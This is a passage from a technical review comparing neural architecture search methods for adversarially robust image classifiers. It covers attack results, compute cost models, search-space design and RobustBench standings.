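| None | 85.37% | 90.64% | 85.92% |
| FGSM | 59.12% | 81.31% | 62.45% |
| 20-step PGD | 51.32% | 50.51% | 55.87% |
| 100-step PGD | 50.91% | 45.73% | 55.43% |
| AutoPGD | 49.96% | 29.31% | 54.84% |
| AutoAttack | 48.52% | 16.03% | 52.66% |

ABanditNAS beats every other network in the paper by almost 19 points under FGSM. It is about level with DARTS under twenty-step PGD, but last by a wide margin under AutoAttack. Its accuracy drops 34 points from twenty-step PGD to AutoAttack, while the other searched networks lose two to five points. Ou and colleagues conclude that ABanditNAS was not really trained to be robust.

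The likely cause is that ABanditNAS's gradients are a poor guide for an attacker, so FGSM and plain PGD miss nearby adversarial examples. A transfer test supports this. Ou and colleagues used PGD to make adversarial images for ARNAS, then tested other networks on them. ABanditNAS classified 67.80% of them correctly, 13.5 points fewer than under an FGSM attack made for ABanditNAS itself. AdvRush did better on the transferred images than under its own FGSM attack, with 64.65% accuracy against 59.98%. The transferred images were made with twenty steps and FGSM takes only one, but the AdvRush result shows that the extra steps are not normally enough to make up for targeting a different network.

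Another warning sign was that increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowered ABanditNAS's accuracy by 4.8 points, while no other network in the table lost more than 1.2. Anyone who has only PGD results for a new search method can run this check with little extra computation, although a network can pass it and still not be robust.

Weak attacks can exaggerate the gains of other direct searches too. On CIFAR-100, AdvRush leads P-DARTS by 9.2 points under FGSM but by only 4.3 under twenty-step PGD. On Tiny-ImageNet, Ou and colleagues report that ARNAS keeps 50.00% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 24.36% for P-DARTS, and they present this as evidence that the architecture transfers well to harder tasks. Under twenty-step PGD, however, ARNAS falls to 21.49%, below the 22.74% of the clean-searched P-DARTS. ARNAS loses four points to the single-step attack and another 29 to the twenty-step one, a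 pattern that looks a lot like that of ABanditNAS.

Even that result depends on which accuracy is used for P-DARTS. *Differentiable Search of Accurate and Robust Architectures* (2022), an earlier paper with the same arrangement of channels and several identical transfer results, lists P-DARTS at 17.27% under twenty-step PGD on Tiny-ImageNet. The ARNAS paper lists it at 22.74%, the figure that Mok and colleagues published. ARNAS's 21.49% is 4.2 points above the first figure and 1.3 points below the second.

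## What each route costs

These gains are small and uncertain, so the amount of computation needed to get them matters. For a direct search, that amount depends mainly on how many networks it trains adversarially and for how long.

### Eight passes for each update

In standard training, each weight update takes one forward pass, which computes the loss on a batch of images, and one backward pass, which computes how the loss depends on the weights. Seven-step PGD adds a forward and a backward pass for every attack step, because each step starts from the images that the previous step produced. An eighth pair of passes then updates the weights. Guo and colleagues' pseudo-code for RobNet's supernet likewise runs a loop of attack steps before each update. Adversarial training therefore takes about eight times as much computation as standard training for the same number of updates.

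The real multiplier can be lower than eight. A backward pass does roughly twice the work of a forward pass, and about half of that work computes gradients for the weights, which an attack does not use. Skipping this half during the attack lowers the multiplier to about 5.7. Training schedules also differ. Mok and colleagues ran standard training for 600 epochs but adversarial training for 200, so their adversarial runs took about 2.7 times as many passes.

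For ImageNet, where adversarial training can occupy hundreds of GPUs for days, Guo and colleagues used a shortcut called "free" adversarial training. It uses each backward pass to update both the images and the weights, and repeats each batch several times, four in their case, so that the attack can build up.

### A worked cost model

The following model is only an illustration. The unit of compute is one standard training run, and an adversarial run takes $k = 8$ units. A search trains $N = 150$ candidates separately, the number that Wu and colleagues allowed each search on NAS-Bench-201.

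- The two-stage route trains all the candidates on clean images and hardens the winner, at a cost of $N + k = 158$ units.
- The direct route trains all the candidates adversarially and then retrains the winner on the full training set, at a cost of $kN + k = 1{,}208$ units.
- A mixed plan trains all the candidates on clean images, adversarially trains the ten most accurate, and keeps the most robust, at a cost of $N + 10k = 230$ units.

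The direct route takes 7.6 times as much compute as the two-stage route, and the ratio approaches eight as the number of candidates grows. The mixed plan takes less than a fifth as much compute as the direct route. Retraining its winner on the full training set, as the direct route does, would bring its total to 238.

The mixed plan uses clean accuracy to discard the weak candidates, on which the clean and robust rankings mostly agree, then adversarially trains the rest to choose among them. On NAS-Bench-201, it could gain at most about 0.4 points over local search guided by clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues did not test such a plan, but it can be simulated from the published accuracies.

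Liu, Cheng and Jin's results suggest how much re-ranking can help in a larger space. They fully trained 16 finalists from their robust search, and accuracy under twenty-step PGD ranged from 52.0% to 53.1% and averaged 52.6%. Choosing the best finalist instead of a random one gained about half a point. Some of that gain is probably luck, since they trained each finalist only once. In the mixed plan, training each of the ten finalists three times would reduce the luck and raise the total to 390 units, still a third of the direct route's total.

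Using a supernet greatly changes these compute totals. Suppose training one on clean images takes as much compute as two standard runs, and scoring candidates takes almost none.

| Plan | Search | Adversarial training afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, separate candidates | 150 | 8 | 158 |
| Mixed, separate candidates | 150 | 80 | 230 |
| Direct, separate candidates | 1,200 | 8 | 1,208 |
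| Two-stage, supernet | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Mixed, supernet | 2 | 80 | 82 |
| Direct, supernet | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Stand-in measure, clean-trained supernet | about 2 | 8 | about 10 |
| Stand-in measure, no training | about 0 | 8 | about 8 |

With a supernet, the direct route takes only 14 more units of computation than the two-stage route. The mixed plan takes more than the direct route, because adversarially training ten finalists needs far more computation than adversarially training one supernet. But it compares the finalists using their own weights, which avoids the ranking errors that shared weights cause.

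However, scoring sometimes takes substantial compute. RobNet's fine-tuning of 1,000 sub-networks took 3,000 epochs of adversarial training, equal to 15 full runs of 200 epochs, or 120 units. For RobNet-free, Guo and colleagues used a filter that reduced this stage from 900 epochs to 204, about one full run.

### What the benchmark cost

Wu and colleagues report how much compute they used to train each architecture separately. One pass through the 6,466 architectures, for one dataset and one random seed, took about 34 hours on 350 NVIDIA T4 GPUs. The whole benchmark took about 107,000 GPU-hours for some 58,000 runs, or 1.8 GPU-hours per run, including the attacks used for testing.

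If a standard run took an eighth of that time, one unit in the model would be about 0.23 GPU-hours. The two-stage route would then take about 36 GPU-hours, the mixed plan 53 and the direct route 278. All three are feasible, but only because these networks are small and train briefly. Zhu and colleagues list 1,800 GPU-days for NASNet-A, an early clean search that trained its candidates separately. Eight times that would be 14,400 GPU-days, or 39 years on a single GPU.

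### Reported search times

The table gives reported search times on CIFAR-10. The DARTS and P-DARTS times come from Zhu and colleagues, who also developed RNAS, and the RACL time comes from the survey by Gambella and colleagues. MORAS-SH is the search by Liu, Cheng and Jin.

| Search | Attack used in the search | Time | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-DARTS | None | 0.3 GPU-days | Not given |
| DARTS, first-order | None | 0.4 GPU-days | Not given |
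| DARTS, second-order | None | 1 GPU-day | Not given |
| RACL | None | About 0.5 GPU-days | Not given |
| DSRNA, Jacobian bound | None | 0.4 GPU-days | GTX 1080 Ti |
| DSRNA, certified bound | None | 4 GPU-days | GTX 1080 Ti |
| AdvRush | None | Not given | V100 and 2080 Ti |
| RNAS-uniform | Random noise | 0.5 GPU-days | Not given |
| RNAS-max | 10-step PGD | 4.3 GPU-days | Not given |
| RobNet | 7-step PGD | Not given | Not given |
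| ARNAS | 7-step PGD | Not given | RTX 2080 Ti |
| MORAS-SH | 7-step PGD | About 5 days | Titan RTX |

These times support only rough comparisons. A GPU-day means different amounts of work on different cards, and most entries omit the card model. The times also cover different amounts of searching. The second-order DARTS search took about four GPU-days counting its four repeats, as long as one run of DSRNA with its certified bound. The entry for MORAS-SH combines two days of supernet training with a three-day limit on the search.

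The fairest comparisons are between two versions of one method. Hosseini and colleagues ran both versions of DSRNA on the same card, and the version using the certified bound took ten times as long as the one using the Jacobian bound. A stand-in measure can therefore take as much compute as an attack. RNAS-max took 8.6 times as long as RNAS-uniform, so attacks slow supernet searches about as much as you would expect from the number of passes.

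For methods without a reported time, we can estimate the cost roughly from the procedure. AdvRush should take little longer than a DARTS search of the same length, since it applies its curvature penalty only near the end. RobNet is harder to estimate because Gambella and colleagues list its cost as fine-tuning a pre-trained supernet, which omits the adversarial training that Guo and colleagues ran on the supernet themselves.

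For ARNAS, even the length of the search is uncertain. Ou and colleagues describe 50 epochs, but *Differentiable Search of Accurate and Robust Architectures* describes 30, with a smaller attack limit of 2/255. The two papers seem to report the same network, because the size and the CIFAR-10 accuracy on every test match, so it is unclear which search found it. Both searches use seven-step attacks, so the smaller limit would not reduce computation, but the shorter schedule would cut the number of epochs by 40%.

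Final training and testing can also take more compute than the search. *RoHNAS* (2022), which looks for networks that are both robust and efficient on particular hardware, reports that experiments with its fast evaluation method took 2,000 V100 GPU-hours, and that final training and PGD tests took another 8,000.

### Cheaper attacks and two levels of precision

A search can save computation by scoring candidates under a weaker attack than the one used to train them. Liu, Cheng and Jin trained their supernet against seven-step PGD but scored sub-networks under FGSM. They estimate a roughly eightfold saving, although counting passes through the network, including the final classification of each altered image, gives a factor of five or six. Scoring under FGSM is reasonable when the weights are adversarially trained, since the adversarially trained networks in NAS-Bench-201 ranked almost identically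 under FGSM and PGD. Weakening the attack used to train the supernet is riskier, because networks can overfit to FGSM and the random noise in RNAS-uniform lowered robust accuracy by five points.

MORAS-SH also evaluates candidates at two levels of precision, an approach known as bi-fidelity evaluation.

1. It scores 200 architectures on all 10,000 validation images, using weights from the supernet.
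2. A small model learns to predict the average of clean and adversarial error from a description of the architecture.
3. An evolutionary search tests each new candidate on only 20% of the validation images. It tries to lower three numbers: the clean error, the adversarial error and the small model's prediction.
4. Every 20 generations, the search scores ten more architectures on the full set and retrains the small model.
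5. At the end, it tests the surviving candidates on the full set and discards those that another candidate beats on both clean and adversarial error.

The 2,000-image test is too noisy to distinguish candidates with similar accuracy. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.1 points with 2,000 images and 0.5 with 10,000. Comparing candidates on the same images cancels some of this noise. Two versions of the small model produced 91 and 43 candidates. The final test cut each group to eight, and the researchers then trained these 16 in full.

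Liu, Cheng and Jin also ran three-day searches with only one level of precision. The search that used only the full validation set completed too few generations to find good architectures. The search that used only the 20% sample produced four finalists, which averaged 52.4% under twenty-step PGD after full training, compared with 52.6% for the 16 finalists from bi-fidelity evaluation, which combines the two. Combining them therefore gave a slightly better result for the same search time, but most of the benefit came from making each test faster.

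Both levels of MORAS-SH use the same supernet, so testing on more images cannot correct errors in the supernet's ranking. Correcting them requires training the finalists separately.

### Hardening one architecture against several threats

A clean search does not depend on any attack, so a user can adversarially train the architecture it finds against several threats without searching again. A direct search may need to be repeated for each threat. In the model, covering three threats with separately trained candidates takes 174 units by the two-stage route and 3,624 by direct search. The mixed plan takes 390, because it can reuse the clean training and repeat only the ten adversarial runs for each threat. With supernets, the two-stage route takes 26 units and the direct route takes 72.

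This advantage matters only if the best architecture changes with the threat. The NAS-Bench-201 results at the smaller perturbation limit and NERO-Net's lead under $\ell_2$ attacks suggest that it can change. But NERO-Net's lead was over a clean-searched network, so a clean search does not necessarily find a good architecture for every threat.

Other results suggest that one direct search can serve more than one dataset or type of attack. Guo and colleagues searched on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, then trained RobNet-large on ImageNet with a limit of 4/255. It kept 37.1% accuracy under 100-step PGD, compared with 36.0% for a ResNet-152 with more than four times as many weights. WsrNAS covers a range of attack sizes in a single search, which takes 3.6 to 4 GPU-days according to Gambella and colleagues. Hosseini and colleagues report advantages for DSRNA under attacks with different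 norms, but the doubts about how they trained their networks also apply to this result.

*Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) argues that architectures found by robust search are specific to one dataset. The published transfer results mostly contradict this. Under 100-step PGD, RobNet-free, which was found on CIFAR-10, beat ResNet-50 by 8.4 points on street-number images and by 1.5 points on CIFAR-100. These tests changed the images but not the kind of attack, so they do not show whether an architecture found for $\ell_\infty$ attacks also suits $\ell_2$ attacks. Adversarially training P-DARTS and AdvRush against $\ell_2$ attacks with the same recipe would test this directly, and would take only two training runs per random seed.

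Mousavi and colleagues report that ProARD cuts computation by a factor of 60 through reuse across devices. The saving depends on how many devices a user needs to serve, and someone who needs only one network may save nothing.

### What the extra computation buys

Searching on PGD accuracy in NAS-Bench-201 gained 0.3 points, but it would take about 1,050 extra units, or 240 GPU-hours at the benchmark's rate, if each candidate were trained separately. For most users, the gain is too small to justify the extra compute.

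Supernets make a direct search much easier to justify. The extra compute is then about 14 units in the model, or a few GPU-days in practice, and the networks found this way range from slightly worse than P-DARTS to about four points better. Adding more compute brings smaller gains. Liu, Cheng and Jin compare their MORAS-SH with MSRobNet, a search that trains eight supernets instead of one. They report that MSRobNet took about 17 days, compared with five for MORAS-SH, and that its best network was 0.3 points more robust under twenty-step PGD.

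The total compute also depends on the size of the winning network. ARNAS performs 2.3 times as many operations per image as P-DARTS, so adversarially training it takes about 18 units instead of 8. Those ten extra units are almost as much as the extra compute in the model for an adversarial supernet search. A user could also put extra compute into widening a clean-searched network. Doubling its operations would add eight units of adversarial training and gain roughly 1.6 points, the rate that Huang, Wang and colleagues' results imply, which is comparable to the gain from many direct searches. But the wider network would also need twice the computation for every image it classifies in use, whereas a better cell of the same size found by direct search would need no more.

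## Search spaces, larger datasets and other model types

Both routes can choose only from the architectures that the search space contains. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the space a user searches, and let $\mathcal{B}$ be a larger set of designs that includes it. The robust accuracy lost by taking the clean winner from $\mathcal{A}$ instead of the best design in $\mathcal{B}$ has two parts:

$$\max_{b\in\mathcal{B}}R(b)-R(a_{\mathrm{clean}})=\Big[\max_{b\in\mathcal{B}}R(b)-\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}R(a)\Big]+\Big[\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}R(a)-R(a_{\mathrm{clean}})\Big].$$

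The first bracket is the loss from searching a space that leaves out the best designs, and a better search score can't recover any of it. The second is the selection loss. In the published results, the first looks larger than the second.

### Different cells near the input and the output

Ou and colleagues argue that most direct searches use a space designed for standard training. In the DARTS space, all the cells that keep the image the same size share one design, and the number of channels doubles each time the image shrinks. Neither a clean-accuracy search nor a direct robust search in that space can find a network with one kind of cell near the input and another near the output. Spaces that describe a network layer by layer, which Gambella and colleagues call "entire-structured", can include such networks.

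ARNAS searches for two cell designs, one for the first two stages and one for the last, and doubles the channels only once. In the ablation described earlier, these changes together raised clean accuracy from 83.16% to 85.92% and accuracy under twenty-step PGD from 51.82% to 55.87%. The PGD gain is 4.05 points, although the paper's text gives 2.78.

Changing the search score within one space had a much smaller effect. Wu and colleagues gained 0.3 points on NAS-Bench-201 by guiding local search with PGD accuracy instead of clean accuracy. ARNAS with the conventional layout was only 0.5 points ahead of the clean-searched P-DARTS.

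By the earlier estimate, extra computation would account for about 1.9 of the 4.05 points. The remaining two points are several times the gain from changing the score, but they are based on only one network per layout.

Of the six layouts in the ablation, the most robust also had the highest clean accuracy after adversarial training, by 2.8 points. A designer who compared only these clean accuracies would have chosen the same layout.

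Ou and colleagues also counted the operations in 40 of the best architectures from four searches. Cells in the first two stages mostly use separable convolutions, while those in the last stage mostly use dilated convolutions and have no skip connections. The researchers suggest that dilated convolutions make the last stage less sensitive because they have fewer adjustable weights. The failed DARTS searches with an adversarial loss also chose dilated convolutions, but throughout the network, so low capacity may help only near the output.

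A less restricted search space does not guarantee a better result. Valentim and colleagues also object that cells and fixed skeletons prevent new designs from emerging. NERO-Net can change the order of convolution, normalisation and activation inside a block, and its layers can skip the one just before them. Yet after adversarial training, its winning network was less robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks than the clean-searched network it descended from. Enlarging a search space can raise the best achievable robust accuracy, but it also creates more ways for a flawed score to select the wrong network.

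### Depth and width

Studies of hand-designed residual networks show which choices a search space for adversarial training should include. Huang, Wang and colleagues varied the depth and width of a wide residual network with three stages of five blocks each. Removing blocks from the first or second stage lowered robustness, but removing them from the last stage raised it. The best of their 125 depth settings had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the third.

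Narrowing the last stage to 40% of its width worked about as well. Either change raised accuracy under twenty-step PGD from about 52% to 54%, and the narrower network had fewer weights, 17 million against 22 million. Combining the two changes did not raise accuracy further, and removing the last stage altogether lowered it by two points.

Their theoretical explanation uses the Lipschitz constant, as RACL does. For a fully connected network whose weights are random with standard deviation $\sigma_j$ in layer $j$, they derive the bound

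$$L \le \prod_{j=1}^{n}\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j ,$$

where $h_j$ is the width of layer $j$. With $\sigma_j$ fixed, making every layer four times as wide doubles each factor, so the bound grows very quickly in a deep network. But common ways of setting the starting weights make $\sigma_j$ shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{h}$, which cancels the effect of width. The bound also gives no reason to treat the last stage differently from the first.

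In their measurements, narrowing the first stage made that stage less sensitive to attacks but not the network as a whole. Narrowing the second stage made the whole network less sensitive but did not improve its robust accuracy. Lower sensitivity outweighed the lost capacity only when the last stage was narrowed.

Huang, Lu and colleagues tested 343 depth settings and 512 width settings. Total depth and total width correlated little with robustness, but their distribution across the stages mattered a great deal. The best networks had depths in a ratio of about 2 : 2 : 1 and widths in a ratio of about 2 : 2.5 : 1.

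For a fixed number of operations, the researchers also recommend making total depth 70% of the sum of total depth and total width. Depth counts blocks, and width counts multiples of a base number of channels. WideResNet-28-10, a standard choice in this literature, has four blocks and a width of 10 in each of its three stages, so its depth share is 12/(12 + 30), or 29%. Their smallest redesign has a total depth of 35 and a total width of 15, which gives 70%. It was more robust than WideResNet-70-16, with about one-fourteenth of the weights and one-eighth of the operations.

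Two other groups found an advantage for depth. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), a 46-layer network was 0.96 points more robust than a wider 28-layer one that took about as long to train. In *Robust Principles* (2023), Peng, Xu and colleagues adversarially trained randomly sampled networks on ImageNet and compared their ratios of width to depth, which they calculated by dividing channels by blocks in every stage except the last and averaging the results. The best networks had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. ResNet-50 has 64, 128 and 256 channels in stages of three, four and six blocks, so its ratio is 32. Changing its depth and width to lower the ratio to 9 raised accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255 from 30.6% to 33.9%.

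### Rules that conflict with clean-accuracy practice

The table sets common choices in networks designed for clean accuracy beside the findings of these groups.

| Design choice | Common choice for clean accuracy | Finding under adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Channels in the last stage | Double them again | Use fewer |
| Order within a block | Activation after convolution | Activation before convolution |
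| Activations per block | One, in recent designs | Three |
| First layer | Separate patches, in recent designs | Overlapping convolutions |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | Include it | Harmful on CIFAR-10, helpful on ImageNet |
| Parallel and hierarchical convolutions | Include them | Helpful in bottleneck blocks |
| Normalisation | Batch normalisation | Batch normalisation |
| Smooth activation functions | Common in transformers | Depends on the training recipe |

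An activation is the nonlinear function that follows a convolution. Batch normalisation rescales values using averages over a batch of images. A bottleneck block reduces the number of channels before its main convolution and restores it afterwards.

Clean and robust accuracy conflict most clearly over the number of activations. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, has one activation per block instead of three because this raised its clean accuracy. Peng and colleagues tried every placement of one, two or three activations in a ResNet-50 block. Average accuracy under attack was 30.4% with three activations, 29.0% with two and 24.8% with one. A search for clean accuracy that could vary this number might therefore choose an architecture with robust accuracy several points lower.

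Other changes improve both clean and robust accuracy. Huang, Lu and colleagues took a very large wide residual network, changed its block type, split the block's convolutions into parallel and hierarchical parts, and added their modified squeeze-and-excitation layer. Accuracy under twenty-step PGD rose from 56.8% to 60.5%, and clean accuracy after adversarial training rose from 85.5% to 86.6%. Most of the gain came from the hierarchical convolutions, which had already performed well under standard training.

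The ranking of activation functions depends on the training recipe. With a basic 100-epoch recipe, Huang, Lu and colleagues found that ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, usually matched or beat smoother functions. With a 400-epoch recipe that also averaged the weights over time, the smooth function SiLU did better. A direct search that uses the short recipe could therefore choose the wrong function for a network later trained with the long one.

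NAS-Bench-201 and the DARTS space fix nearly all the choices in the table in advance, so a clean search in either space can't get those choices wrong. The 0.4-point estimate of selection loss from NAS-Bench-201 may therefore be too low for a space that leaves them open.

### From small images to ImageNet

The three datasets on which Wu and colleagues found similar robustness rankings have no images larger than 32 × 32 pixels. ARNAS, which Ou and colleagues found by searching on CIFAR-10, kept its lead over P-DARTS on two other small-image datasets, by 3.7 points under twenty-step PGD on CIFAR-100 and by 2.4 points on street-number images. On Tiny-ImageNet, it fell behind P-DARTS, and an ordinary wide residual network beat both with 24.8%.

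At least one rule reverses on full-size images. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that squeeze-and-excitation layers lowered robustness on CIFAR-10, but Peng and colleagues found that the layers raised both clean and robust accuracy by about two points on ImageNet. Peng and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of the reduction ratio, which sets how far the layer compresses its summary of the channels. They used a ratio of 4 and report that the earlier study used 16. But in their own tests on a wide residual network, the layer reduced robustness only at ratios above 32, so the ratio alone can't explain the conflict.

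Peng and colleagues combined their rules and used PGD to adversarially train the resulting networks on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, the usual limit for ImageNet.

| Network | Weights | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 63.87% | 34.96% |
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 67.06% | 39.78% |
| WideResNet-101-2 | 127 million | 69.30% | 42.00% |
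| Redesigned ResNet-50 | 26 million | 70.17% | 44.14% |
| Redesigned ResNet-101 | 46 million | 71.88% | 46.26% |
| Redesigned WideResNet-101-2 | 104 million | 73.44% | 48.94% |

These six networks rank in the same order by clean accuracy as by accuracy under AutoAttack. The redesigned ResNet-50 beats a standard network with almost five times as many weights. The redesigns gained 6.5 to 9.2 points on ImageNet, but mostly one to three on CIFAR-10.

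The rankings by clean and robust accuracy agree less well for networks that differ only slightly. Peng and colleagues list 15 versions of ResNet-50, most with a single change to the first layer, the activation function or the block. Across these versions, clean accuracy and accuracy under ten-step PGD have a rank correlation of about 0.62, though the version with SiLU ranks first on both.

All these clean accuracies were measured after adversarial training. They show that the two goals rarely conflict in adversarially trained networks, but the two-stage route selects networks by their clean accuracy after standard training, which may rank them differently.

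### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention to let each patch draw on information from all the others. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) compared a small transformer, ViT-S, with ConvNeXt-T and with an intermediate design, Isotropic ConvNeXt-S. They tested each with its usual first layer, which cuts the image into separate patches, and with a "convolutional stem" of several overlapping convolutions.

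Their basic recipe trains adversarially for 50 epochs from random weights. The full recipe starts from clean-trained weights, augments the training images more heavily and runs for 300 epochs. Both recipes train against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of radius 4/255. The last column shows accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks of radius 2, which neither recipe uses in training.

| Network | Clean, basic | AutoAttack, basic | Clean, full | AutoAttack, full | $\ell_2$ attack, full |
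|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 64.0% | 37.1% | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 64.2% | 37.6% | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 60.5% | 31.7% | 69.0% | 44.2% | 36.6% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 62.1% | 33.5% | 70.2% | 45.9% | 49.2% |
| ViT-S | 61.5% | 31.8% | 69.2% | 44.0% | 37.5% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 62.8% | 34.4% | 72.5% | 48.1% | 50.4% |

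With the basic recipe, the six networks rank in the same order on clean accuracy and on accuracy under AutoAttack. With the full recipe, two pairs of neighbouring networks swap places between the two rankings, but ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem is first in both. ConvNeXt does well here even though it has only one activation per block, so a design with one unfavourable choice can still do well overall.

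Clean accuracy predicts robustness to $\ell_2$ attacks much less well. With the full recipe, adding a convolutional stem to ConvNeXt-T raised clean accuracy by 0.3 points but accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks by 10.4 points. Anyone who expects several kinds of attack should therefore test robustness to each one directly, even when clean accuracy predicts robustness to the attack used in training.

The recipe mattered more than the choice of network. Moving from the basic to the full recipe raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 11.5 to 13.7 points, while the best and worst networks under the full recipe differed by 5.5 points.

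Much of that improvement came from clean-trained weights, which added between 4.5 and 9.9 points in 50 epochs of adversarial training. This changes the earlier advice that fresh weights are the safer default. Singh and colleagues found clean-trained weights better for all six networks on ImageNet, where adversarial training from random weights can fail completely. The clean-trained weights required an extra training run, so the comparison does not use equal computation. Still, later extending adversarial training from 50 to 300 epochs added only 2.0 to 5.7 points. The two-stage route may have a practical advantage, since clean-searched networks often come with clean-trained weights.

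### Missing comparisons on ImageNet and transformers

No published study compares the two routes on full-size ImageNet by searching the same space for clean accuracy and again for robustness, then adversarially training both winners in the same way. Guo and colleagues trained a directly searched RobNet on ImageNet but compared it with hand-designed ResNets. Devaguptapu and colleagues attacked clean-searched networks, among others, but these had not been adversarially trained. No such comparison exists for vision transformers, even on small images.

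*RobustART* (2021), a robustness benchmark on ImageNet, covers 49 hand-designed architectures and 1,200 produced by architecture search. A sample of those 1,200 would be good for measuring selection loss. Adversarial training would require less computation relative to standard training than it does on CIFAR-10, because Singh and colleagues used only two attack steps. Each update would then need about three pairs of passes through the network instead of eight.

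### The RobustBench leaders

The leading entries on RobustBench did not come from architecture search. In the CIFAR-10 standings of April 2026, the top 21 entries all use a wide residual network, alone or with additions. The leader, WideResNet-94-16, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. It was trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. None of the 99 entries lists an architecture from any of the searches discussed here. The best vision transformer ranks 44th, with 57.58% robust accuracy. A wide residual network, WideResNet-70-16, also leads on CIFAR-100, with 42.66% robust accuracy.

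Among networks built from design rules, the redesigned WideResNet-70-16 by Peng and colleagues ranks fourth, with 71.07%, and networks by Huang, Lu and colleagues and by Huang, Wang and colleagues rank 14th and 24th. But Peng and colleagues' network is only 0.38 points ahead of an ordinary WideResNet-70-16 trained on the same 50 million synthetic images. The same redesign gained 1.94 points with ordinary adversarial training and 1.31 with one million synthetic images. On the smaller WideResNet-28-10, a redesign still gained 3.45 points with one million synthetic images, so more data does not always reduce the benefit of a better architecture.

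Training data and methods explain much larger differences in the standings. One group's WideResNet-70-16 scores 57.14% without extra data and 65.87% with it. PreActResNet-18, a much smaller residual network, reaches 58.50% after training with 100 million synthetic images, which is higher than the WideResNet-70-16 trained without extra data.

ARNAS, at 52.66% under AutoAttack, would rank about 70th, just ahead of a ResNet-18 that reached 52.48% through better data augmentation and no extra data. Ou and colleagues report only 43.22% for ResNet-18. ARNAS has less than half as many weights as ResNet-18 and might also improve with the better training method. The standings include no searched network trained with the best current methods, so we can't tell from them whether searched architectures would keep their lead under such training.
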